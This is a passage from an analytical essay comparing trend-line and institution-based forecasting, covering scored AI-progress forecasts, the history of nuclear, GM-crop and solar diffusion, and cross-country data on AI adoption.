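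METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain it. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, a straight line fitted to past progress will underestimate future progress by a growing margin. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck, but outsiders can't check most of its reasons because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

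### Forecasts for 2025 and what happened

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared the median predictions with the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches the level human experts reached.

| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
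|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
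| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five tests, and far more accurate on all but SWE-bench Verified, where they missed by 7 percentage points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9. On FrontierMath they missed by less than one percentage point, compared with 17 for a forecast of no change. Some of them had less information than the table suggests, because they answered before the organisers added the results of OpenAI's o3 model. Until then the best FrontierMath score was 2 percent. On public concern, however, a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate, missing by less than 0.2 of a point, compared with 1.4 points for the median respondent.

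Only some people in the survey extended a trend line, and a few dozen written explanations give some idea of who did. On RE-Bench, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement, and the result fell in that range. On Cybench, some of those who explained their forecasts had not extrapolated and had just expected the test to be hard. These explanations support using trend lines, but they come from a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the sample.

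Optimism about the long run does not explain much of the respondents' accuracy. They had volunteered, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group might look accurate in a year of fast progress whatever method it used. But those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

### Most forecasters expected too little

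Other groups did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took six to 18.

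| Who | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
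| *AI 2027* | Annualised revenue of the largest lab, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026, made in August 2025 or later, was lower than the AI Digest respondents' earlier forecast for the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. He often set them halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case progress slowed again. He also read scores on the wrong scale, because on a steady logarithmic trend a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Both errors were in how he chose and read trend lines, and he says his forecasts improved once he corrected them.

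Todd's scoring exaggerates how often forecasts were too low. He was writing in October, before several questions reached their deadlines at the end of 2026. A forecast counts as too low as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be counted as wrong until the deadline. Still, the FrontierMath forecast missed by so much that there is little doubt it was too low, and forecasts for the end of 2025 were also too low.

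The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in an older set of forecasts. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on the largest risks to humanity, and it has since scored their answers to 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their forecasts for three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, were too low. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general distrust of new technology cannot explain the error.

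The forecasts from the institute's later expert panel were again too low. In late 2025 its median expert forecast that the best model would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though the test had only 15 problems, of which it solved five. These results suggest that many good forecasters expected progress to slow down when it didn't. They don't count against trend lines themselves, because the panel and the tournament asked for people's judgement, however they formed it.

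Trend lines are less useful for predicting events that have never happened before. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given such a breakthrough a 7 percent chance by December 2027. He had underestimated how fast FrontierMath scores would rise. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and a trend in test scores can't measure that gap.

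### Does the revenue error count against trend lines?

The AI Digest's respondents forecast little more than half of the revenue that the three labs reached. In proportional terms, roughly half of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion.

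The rest came from growth, because many respondents extrapolated from past rates of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold for the part of 2026 he covers. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

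Extending each company's revenue separately would have worked better. OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion. At the growth rates Todd gives, they would together have reached between $26 billion and $31 billion a year later, and the actual total for the three labs was $30.4 billion. Todd worked out those rates afterwards, so this isn't an out-of-sample test. But it shows that exponential growth was a reasonable assumption and that the respondents had applied it to the wrong series.

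The error counts more heavily against caution about adoption. Someone who expected contracts, regulation and old habits to delay customers would presumably have forecast even less revenue. Use at work also grew faster than most forecasters expected. *AI 2027* is especially informative because it forecast very fast progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in the scenario, yet its revenue forecast was far too low.

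Revenue is only one measure of adoption, however. A few heavy users can raise it without AI spreading to most organisations, and the hospitals in country B could buy nothing while a lab's sales grew fivefold. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment. The AI Digest's respondents expected more public concern than there was, partly because some thought job losses and safety worries would draw attention to AI. People who were fairly accurate about capability therefore expected too little spending and too much public reaction. Their errors were mostly in the conditional term of the formula for combining the two kinds of forecast.

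### Forecasts that involved institutions

Some of the AI Digest's respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because evidence that a model was good at cyberattacks would bring more scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this expectation one of the two main reasons the Cybench forecast was too low. These respondents were reasoning about labs' incentives and informal constraints, and they would have forecast more accurately by following the trend.

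Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gave its own models. The median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' combined Brier score was 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50 percent every time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The largest error was on weapons, and most of it was about capability, since respondents mainly doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help.

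A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework in April 2025. No one could have predicted that from a capability trend line. Someone who had studied how easily OpenAI could rewrite its own rules might have seen the possibility, but the survey had no question about it.

None of these records includes scores for forecasts based on institutional facts such as a regulator's staff, a lab's ownership or a country's visa rules. Most of the questions concern the best model in the world, the combined sales of a few labs or opinion in one country, so differences between institutions had little chance to affect the answers. The records can show how well people extended trends between 2022 and 2026, when AI improved quickly throughout, but not whether forecasts based on institutions would have been more or less accurate.

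## What did institutions predict about earlier technologies?

AI forecasts based on institutions have no scored record yet, but older technologies have spread for long enough to provide one. Economists have traced dozens of these technologies through more than a hundred countries. They found lasting differences between countries, and some evidence that institutions cause part of those differences. It is harder to establish whether anyone could have used institutions to forecast the outcomes.

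### Two centuries of adoption

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Few records show when a country first used a technology, so the two economists inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. Use climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. The estimated dates for steam and motor ships are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates in about two thirds of cases. It failed in some African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war, so the sample leaves out some of the places where institutions changed most.

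In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation in these lags and differences between countries for 18 percent. Another 11 percent is shared between the two, and 17 percent is unexplained. Technology's share is large partly because the sample includes both steamships, which took about a century to reach half the countries, and the internet, which took less than 15 years. Comparing countries on a single technology removes this variation, and country differences then account for about half of what remains. But those differences include wealth, location and schooling as well as institutions, and the draft does not test which of them mattered.

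Lags also shrank by an average of 4.3 years for every ten years later a technology was invented, and this held throughout the two centuries. The trend is useful for forecasting only for a limited time, because extending it in a straight line from the internet's lag of about six years gives a lag of zero for technologies invented in 1997.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries adopt technologies in much the same order from one technology to the next. A forecaster could therefore copy the last technology's ranking without any theory of institutions, though this would have worked badly in East Asia. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries. Japan had closed a similar gap after the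 Meiji restoration brought in a new government in the 1860s. Institutions are an obvious explanation, but a forecaster in 1870 would have had to guess that the reforms would succeed.

A technology's arrival in a country is also a poor guide to how much people there will eventually use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated adoption lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and intensity is how heavily the country uses it after allowing for income and for when use began. With each later year of invention, lags fell by about 1.1 percent in non-Western countries and 0.8 percent in Western ones, so non-Western countries were catching up on timing. But their intensity of use relative to the West fell by 0.5 percent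 per year of invention. On the fitted line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55 percent of Western intensity, and one invented in 1920 at about a third.

Comin and Mestieri mention interest groups, missing roads and scarce credit as possible reasons for low intensity of use, but they do not try to explain why the gap widened. Their result shows that a forecaster who correctly predicts when a technology will reach a country can still be badly wrong about how much people there will use it.

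The gap may have begun to close. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies. Developing countries fell further behind in intensity of use for technologies invented before 1990 but caught up for later ones. However, the later ones are just three generations of mobile network, and the data for them cover how many people are within reach of a signal rather than how many use it.

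### Technologies that threaten an old one

To show that institutions matter, a researcher has to separate their effects from those of wealth and everything else that accompanies them. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) does this by comparing different technologies in the same countries. If incumbents use politics to block rivals, institutions should matter most when a new technology is only moderately better than the old one, as the telephone was compared with the telegraph. The telegraph had cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, an improvement too large for any lobby of couriers to block.

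*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* covers 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries and uses four institutional variables. Technologies with a close rival spread relatively further in democracies and in countries with effective courts, and relatively less under military rule and where the legislature was more independent. In the 2006 draft, these effects amount to about half of the observed variation in how far such technologies had spread.

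In the second half of the nineteenth century, China, Spain and Portugal were about equally undemocratic, but China was decades behind in building railways. China had navigable rivers and canals, and boat owners and officials who profited from them fought the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and builders were refused permits. Spain and Portugal had no comparable waterways, and Spain gave railway builders tax breaks and cheap land. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track, a length Portugal had reached 37 years earlier and Spain 45 years earlier.

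The results held when Comin and Hobijn used data on institutions from five years earlier, which a forecaster would have had. In other ways the study depends on later knowledge. They applied ratings of the courts made between 1980 and 1983 to the whole two centuries, and they relied on histories to decide which technologies had close rivals. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant, although the effect of an independent legislature remained. The study is therefore better evidence about differences between countries than about what happens when a country changes its institutions. Comin and Hobijn made no forecasts for technologies outside the sample.

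### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors running by 2000. It had 104. Planners had assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing at about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. New orders had almost stopped by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so public fear after the accident cannot be the main reason the forecast failed.

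French planners also overestimated demand for electricity. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, reports that an official commission in 1973 projected consumption of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but actual consumption was 430. The state electricity company, EDF, initially planned 80 pressurised-water reactors and 20 fast breeders. France built 58 pressurised-water reactors, which supplied close to 80 percent of its electricity, and came much nearer to its plan than the United States did. Since both countries overestimated demand, that error cannot explain the difference between them.

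Grubler's explanation is institutional. EDF ordered reactors in bulk and managed construction itself. A small group of state engineers, trained at the same elite schools, filled the senior posts in the ministry, EDF and the atomic energy agency. Safety rules were stable and the public had little influence. EDF saved engineers' good ideas for the next series of reactors rather than changing the current one. The reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a sample of American reactors.

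The same institutions did not keep costs down. By Grubler's figures, the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations of French reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* uses later figures from the national audit office and finds a smaller increase. It also finds that costs fell as EDF repeated a given size and type. Both accounts suggest that changing the design was expensive. EDF's resistance to design changes weakened in the 1980s, and the last four reactors took an average of 126 months to build.

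American costs rose much faster. Engineers often forecast costs with a learning curve known as Wright's law:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the total amount built so far, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Each time x doubles, the cost changes by a factor of 2^(−b). A common guideline for new reactor designs assumes that costs fall 6 percent per doubling. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, fitted the curve to 107 American plants and found that costs rose 115 percent per doubling. After three doublings, costs would be 17 percent lower under the guideline but about ten times as high at the historical rate. Repeating a design didn't lower costs either, since the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs that Americans built in quantity.

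Regulation explains some of the rise in nuclear construction costs. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase for one common reactor design came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and site supervision. A government cost database lists new safety rules as a cause, but also constant redesign, rework and low morale. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules only partly explained why containment buildings became more expensive. A forecaster who had counted new regulations would have predicted that costs would rise, but probably not by how much.

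Whether a country relies on one utility and an imported design seems to be a better predictor of how quickly it builds reactors than of what it pays for them. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study, South Korea's costs fell continuously. A single company owned the country's plants and had begun with imported designs. France had also relied on one utility and an American design, but its costs rose.

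The South Korean figures are also disputed. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the figures exclude interest paid during construction and that the data are selective. Excluding interest leaves out part of the cost of delay, which is one of the main ways institutions can make a plant expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently verified cost data for South Korea are largely missing.

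### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting herbicide-tolerant soybeans commercially in 1996. According to the US Department of Agriculture, these covered 17 percent of soybean land in 1997 and 68 percent in 2001. The companies selling them were ready to sell genetically modified seed in Europe too. But the European Union approved no new genetically modified crop for planting between 1998 and 2010, and farmers there have grown only one in significant quantities, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810.

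The law probably accounts for much of this gap, which is too large for differences in the seed to explain. In 1986 the United States decided to regulate modified crops under its existing laws on food, pests and pesticides. A 1990 European directive required separate approval for each modified organism and gave national governments a vote.

Romania allows a before-and-after comparison. Its farmers grew more than 100,000 hectares of genetically modified soybeans in 2006 but had to stop when the country joined the European Union in January 2007, even though the soil, farmers and seed were the same in both years.

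Other differences within Europe are harder to attribute to law. Spanish farmers have planted MON 810 on roughly 30 percent of their maize land in some years, while France banned it in 2008. Spain has serious trouble with the corn borer, the insect that MON 810 resists, so its farmers also had more to gain from planting it.

A forecast's accuracy also depends on which outcome it predicts. A forecast that Europeans would not grow genetically modified crops would have been nearly right, but it would have been wrong if it had also ruled out using them, because European livestock eat large amounts of imported soya, most of it genetically modified.

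Someone reading the 1990 directive in 1996 could have predicted slower approval in Europe. Predicting that approvals would stop was much harder, because European governments were still granting them. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and trust in food regulators fell across Europe. The directive gave hostile governments a way to block crops, but they used it only because public opinion changed.

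Comin and Hobijn's four variables would have given a worse forecast for genetically modified crops in western Europe. By their results, the crops should have spread quickly there, because modified seed competes closely with ordinary seed and the region had democratic governments, effective courts and no military regimes. In their theory, the producers of the old technology lobby against the new one, and democracy makes politicians less willing to help them. But much of the opposition in Europe came from consumers and environmental groups, and democracy gave those groups influence.

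### Solar power and cost curves

Simple trend lines predicted the price of solar power much better than expert judgement did. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had already tested the method successfully on 62 technologies, fitting several formulas to the early years of each and forecasting the later ones. Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, was the most accurate. A general form of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially.

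Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random surprise. If the surprises are independent, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term accounts for future surprises, and the second accounts for possible error in the estimated drift. The second term is larger in long-range forecasts.

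Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drift is −0.10 a year, K is 0.15 and the forecaster has 20 past changes. The central forecast is that cost in ten years will be 37 percent of today's. The standard error of the logarithm is 0.58, so the range within one standard error is about 21 to 66 percent. Someone forecasting from institutions can rarely calculate a range like this.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from the models that researchers use to plan climate policy. On average, the projections had the cost of solar systems falling by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had it falling by more than 6 percent. The actual rate was 15 percent. Over ten years, a 2.6 percent annual fall adds up to 23 percent, while a 15 percent annual fall adds up to 80 percent. Many of the models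 included a minimum cost or a limit on how fast solar could grow. Past data gave little support for these assumptions, although they seemed prudent.

Institutions still helped produce the trend of falling costs. Wright's law relates the fall in costs to the amount produced, and governments paid for much of the early production. A German law of 2000, for example, guaranteed solar panel owners a price for their electricity for 20 years. A forecaster could ignore such laws only as long as total production kept growing at its old pace.

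A falling world price also doesn't predict which countries will use the technology. Fink and colleagues estimate solar adoption lags for 35 countries, counting from the invention of the silicon cell in 1954. The lag was 39 years at the tenth percentile and 65 years at the ninetieth, so some countries started about 25 years after others.

Cost curves also have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs had not clearly improved, and the same kind of curve misled people about nuclear power. A forecaster therefore needs a way to tell in advance which technologies will get cheaper as solar panels did. One possible sign is where the technology is built. Factories make millions of identical panels, whereas crews build each reactor on its own site, where local rules, labour and management all affect the cost. Institutions may disrupt cost trends more easily when a technology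 is built on site, though two technologies are not enough to establish that.

### Did engineering skills decide which countries gained?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the entire economy than from leading in invention. The countries that do this best have institutions he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

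Ding studies three main cases. In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt machines. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and pulled ahead in productivity. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected it to become the leading economy. It did not, and computers spread more widely through American industry than through Japanese industry.

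The Japanese case is the most useful for forecasting because people at the time made the opposite forecast, based on who led in the newest industries, and were wrong. But Japan's property and stock market bubble also collapsed around 1990, and the long slump that followed would have held back productivity however skilled the country's engineers were.

Historians have other explanations for the earlier cases. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), argues that Britain industrialised first because labour was expensive and coal was cheap, which made machines worth buying. Gavin Wright, in *The Origins of American Industrial Success, 1879–1940* (1990), stresses America's abundant minerals. If they are right, mechanics and engineers may have been plentiful because industry needed them.

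One way to test this is to compare places within one country, since they share a government and most laws. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) studied 41 English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Textile manufacturing grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Literacy and closeness to coal did not predict its growth. This supports Ding's view of which kind of skill matters and counts against Allen, although the study concerns one industry and does not explain why Britain overtook France.

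Ding's theory would have been harder to apply in advance than in hindsight. In 1890 a forecaster could have counted engineering students, but a simple count might have favoured Germany, whose technical universities were admired throughout the world. Ding's answer depends on knowing that machine tools would matter more for overall productivity than chemicals, which was much clearer by 1930 than in 1890.

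### What could forecasters have known beforehand?

The table lists institutional facts that were public at the time and the forecast each would reasonably have supported.

| Forecast | Facts available | What they suggested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors built, from 1974 | One French utility ordering in bulk, many separate American ones | France comes closer to its plan | Correct |
| Reactor costs, from 1974 | The same | French costs stay level or fall | They rose, but less than American costs |
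| Modified crops, from 1996 | Separate European approval law with national votes | Slower spread in Europe | Right direction, far too mild |
| Modified crops, from 1996 | Democracy, effective courts and civilian rule | Fast spread in Europe | Wrong |
| Solar costs, from 2010 | Guaranteed prices in Germany and elsewhere | Growing production, but no figure for cost | Costs fell 15 percent a year |
| Productivity, from 1890 | Engineering schools in Germany and the United States | Unclear | The United States pulled ahead |

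The third column was reconstructed with hindsight, so it probably overstates how useful institutions were for predicting outcomes. Hindsight also biases the choice of cases. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are famous because they spread less than their supporters expected, and solar power because it became so cheap. Few historians study technologies that spread at an ordinary pace under ordinary rules.

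Specific facts about institutions predicted outcomes better than general ones. The number of buyers and the wording of an approval law each predicted the right direction for how widely people would use a technology. Broad ratings of democracy and courts predicted the wrong direction for genetically modified crops. None of these facts gave a usable estimate of costs.

A stricter test would begin with a list of technologies compiled for another purpose, such as the database behind Comin and Mestieri's study, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries. A researcher could estimate how institutions affected the adoption of technologies invented before 1950 and use institutions from 1950 or 1960 to forecast the adoption of later technologies. The researcher could then compare the errors with those from assuming that each country keeps its old ranking.

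The East Asian economies would be the hardest part of that test, because copying the old ranking gives the wrong prediction for them. Comin and Hobijn's institutional variables might fail there too. In the 23 countries they studied, which did not include South Korea or Taiwan, military rule was associated with slower diffusion of technologies that have a close rival, such as the mobile phone. South Korea had military-dominated government for about 25 years after a coup in 1961, and Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, but both adopted the newest technologies about as quickly as the rich democracies did.

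## Do institutions explain why some countries use AI more than others?

Economists have more than a century of records on older technologies, but Microsoft's national figures for AI start in 2025. These figures are useful for comparing countries, but not yet for following one country through a change in its rules. Income and the mix of jobs predict most of the differences between countries. Researchers have found a few institution-like factors that predict some of the rest, but have not shown that any of them causes people to use AI.

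### Measuring use across countries

On 21 September 2026, Microsoft published its latest estimates of AI adoption, which cover people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
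| South Korea | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Global North | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |

The last column comes from press summaries by อินโฟเควสท์ and IT之家. IT之家 repeats the first-quarter figure for the Emirates, but *مايكروسوفت* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper الاتحاد, confirms the newer one.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft measures AI use. Microsoft uses anonymised usage records to count visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian GigaChat. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the records come from more than a billion Windows devices. Microsoft then adjusts the counts for other operating systems, phones, internet access and population.

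In Microsoft's data, someone who opens ChatGPT once counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Phone use is estimated, which matters most in poorer countries, where many people have no computer. Microsoft also adjusts its figures for internet access, so if a researcher finds that internet access or income predicts AI use, the adjustment partly explains the result.

The American figure also looks low beside survey results. The economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, whose work *From Exposure to Adoption* cites, found that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs by early 2026. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so these workers alone would be about 30 percent of the working-age population. If Microsoft's figure of 31.3 percent were right, students and people who use AI only at home would add only about one percentage point. Macs are common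 in the United States, and if their owners use AI more than Windows owners do, Microsoft's estimate would be too low even if it counted Macs correctly. America may therefore rank higher than 21st, though the error would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap with the Emirates.

AI use grew by about a quarter in both the Global North and the Global South between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the North's rate stayed at 1.7 to 1.8 times the South's. Microsoft describes the gap between them as widening, and in percentage points it did widen, from 9.8 to 12.6. Early in adoption, a gap between two groups widens in percentage points if use grows at the same proportional rate in both, even when nothing about their institutions has changed.

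Much of the gap in AI use between the North and the South comes from unequal internet access. About 90 percent of people in the North have access, compared with 66 percent in the South. If only people with access can use AI, roughly 31 percent of them used it in the North in the first quarter and 23 percent in the South, a ratio of 1.3. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the access figures cover all ages and Microsoft used internet access in making its estimates of AI use.

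### What income and jobs predict

Arul Murugan and colleagues, in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated how exposed each of 141 countries is to AI. They began with scores from the International Labour Organization, whose researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on them to score tasks in general. Murugan and colleagues averaged the scores within 40 groups of occupations and weighted each group by its share of a country's jobs:

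n = Σ_j s_j × e_j

s_j is the share of the country's workers in occupation group j, and e_j is that group's exposure. If half of a country's workers have office jobs with an exposure of 0.45 and half have farm jobs with an exposure of 0.10, n is 0.275. Actual scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

Their adoption data come from three companies. Anthropic publishes use of its Claude models per 100,000 working-age people, OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person, and Microsoft publishes the estimates described above. The table gives the percentage of variation between countries that each set of predictors accounts for.

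| Predictors | Claude use (114 countries) | ChatGPT rank (88) | Microsoft's estimate (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 77 | 81 | 61 |
| White-collar share of jobs | 79 | 83 | 65 |
| National income per person | 84 | 87 | 60 |
| White-collar share and income | 86 | 91 | 67 |
| All three | 86 | 91 | 67 |

When exposure is the only predictor, a country with an exposure score 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per person and a figure about 20 percentage points higher in Microsoft's data.

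Exposure adds almost nothing to the other two predictors, but this doesn't show that institutions matter more than capability. The calculation gives an accountant the same exposure in Lagos as in London. White-collar share and income together account for 93 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, which leaves too little to estimate the effect of exposure separately. In the full model for Microsoft's data, a 0.10 rise in exposure goes with a fall of about 1 percentage point in use, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 9. The data also can't show whether use rises as capability improves, because each adoption measure comes from a single period.

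Income and job mix are not institutions either. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks hold 61 percent of American jobs and 14 percent of Indian ones, and no legislature can change that by passing a law. If institutions helped produce these differences, regressions that compare countries at the same income understate the influence of institutions. But a forecaster who already knows a country's income can't improve the forecast by learning that institutions helped create that income.

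None of the regressions includes an institutional variable. They leave 9 percent of the variation unexplained for ChatGPT and 33 percent for Microsoft's estimate. Differences in rules might explain some of this remaining variation among countries with the same income and job mix. Errors in the data and differences in language and age also account for part of it.

### From exposure to use in European workplaces

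*From Exposure to Adoption*, by the economist Golo Henseke, examines what turns exposure to AI into use. It draws on a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, who were interviewed in person, mostly in the first half of the year. Twelve percent said they used AI such as ChatGPT at work, ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. The answers matched a separate survey of companies well, with a correlation of 0.86 across industries and countries.

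Among the fifth of workers in the least exposed occupations, 1.5 percent used AI, compared with nearly 25 percent of the fifth in the most exposed occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with a 10.1-percentage-point increase in use. The increase was 6.6 points after accounting for workers' education and computer use, and 4.9 points after also accounting for their industry and workplace. Exposure predicted use in every country except Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo and Romania.

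Henseke also compared employees within the same occupation. Exposure was more strongly linked to use among those who had a degree or similar qualification, did more abstract work or had more say in how their organisation was run. The survey questions about this last factor included whether managers consulted workers before setting objectives. Workplace size and workers' freedom to choose the order and speed of their own tasks made no clear difference once the model included the other factors.

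Having a say in decisions is the closest of these to an institution, because laws and collective agreements can guarantee it. Someone who expects Europe's worker protections to slow AI might have predicted the opposite result. However, the survey measured how much influence workers felt they had, not how much the rules gave them. Managers may also listen most to employees who would try ChatGPT even without a say in decisions.

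The comparison between countries is less clear. Country still mattered after Henseke controlled for workers' characteristics, jobs and industries, so something about the countries themselves affected use. The share of workers who use a computer almost all the time was the best predictor of how steeply use rose with exposure. Henseke held that share fixed and tested six other characteristics. Training had a correlation of 0.49 with the steepness, which corresponds to about a quarter of the remaining variation. The correlation was 0.41 for abstract work and only 0.04 for output per worker. For workers' influence it was 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance.

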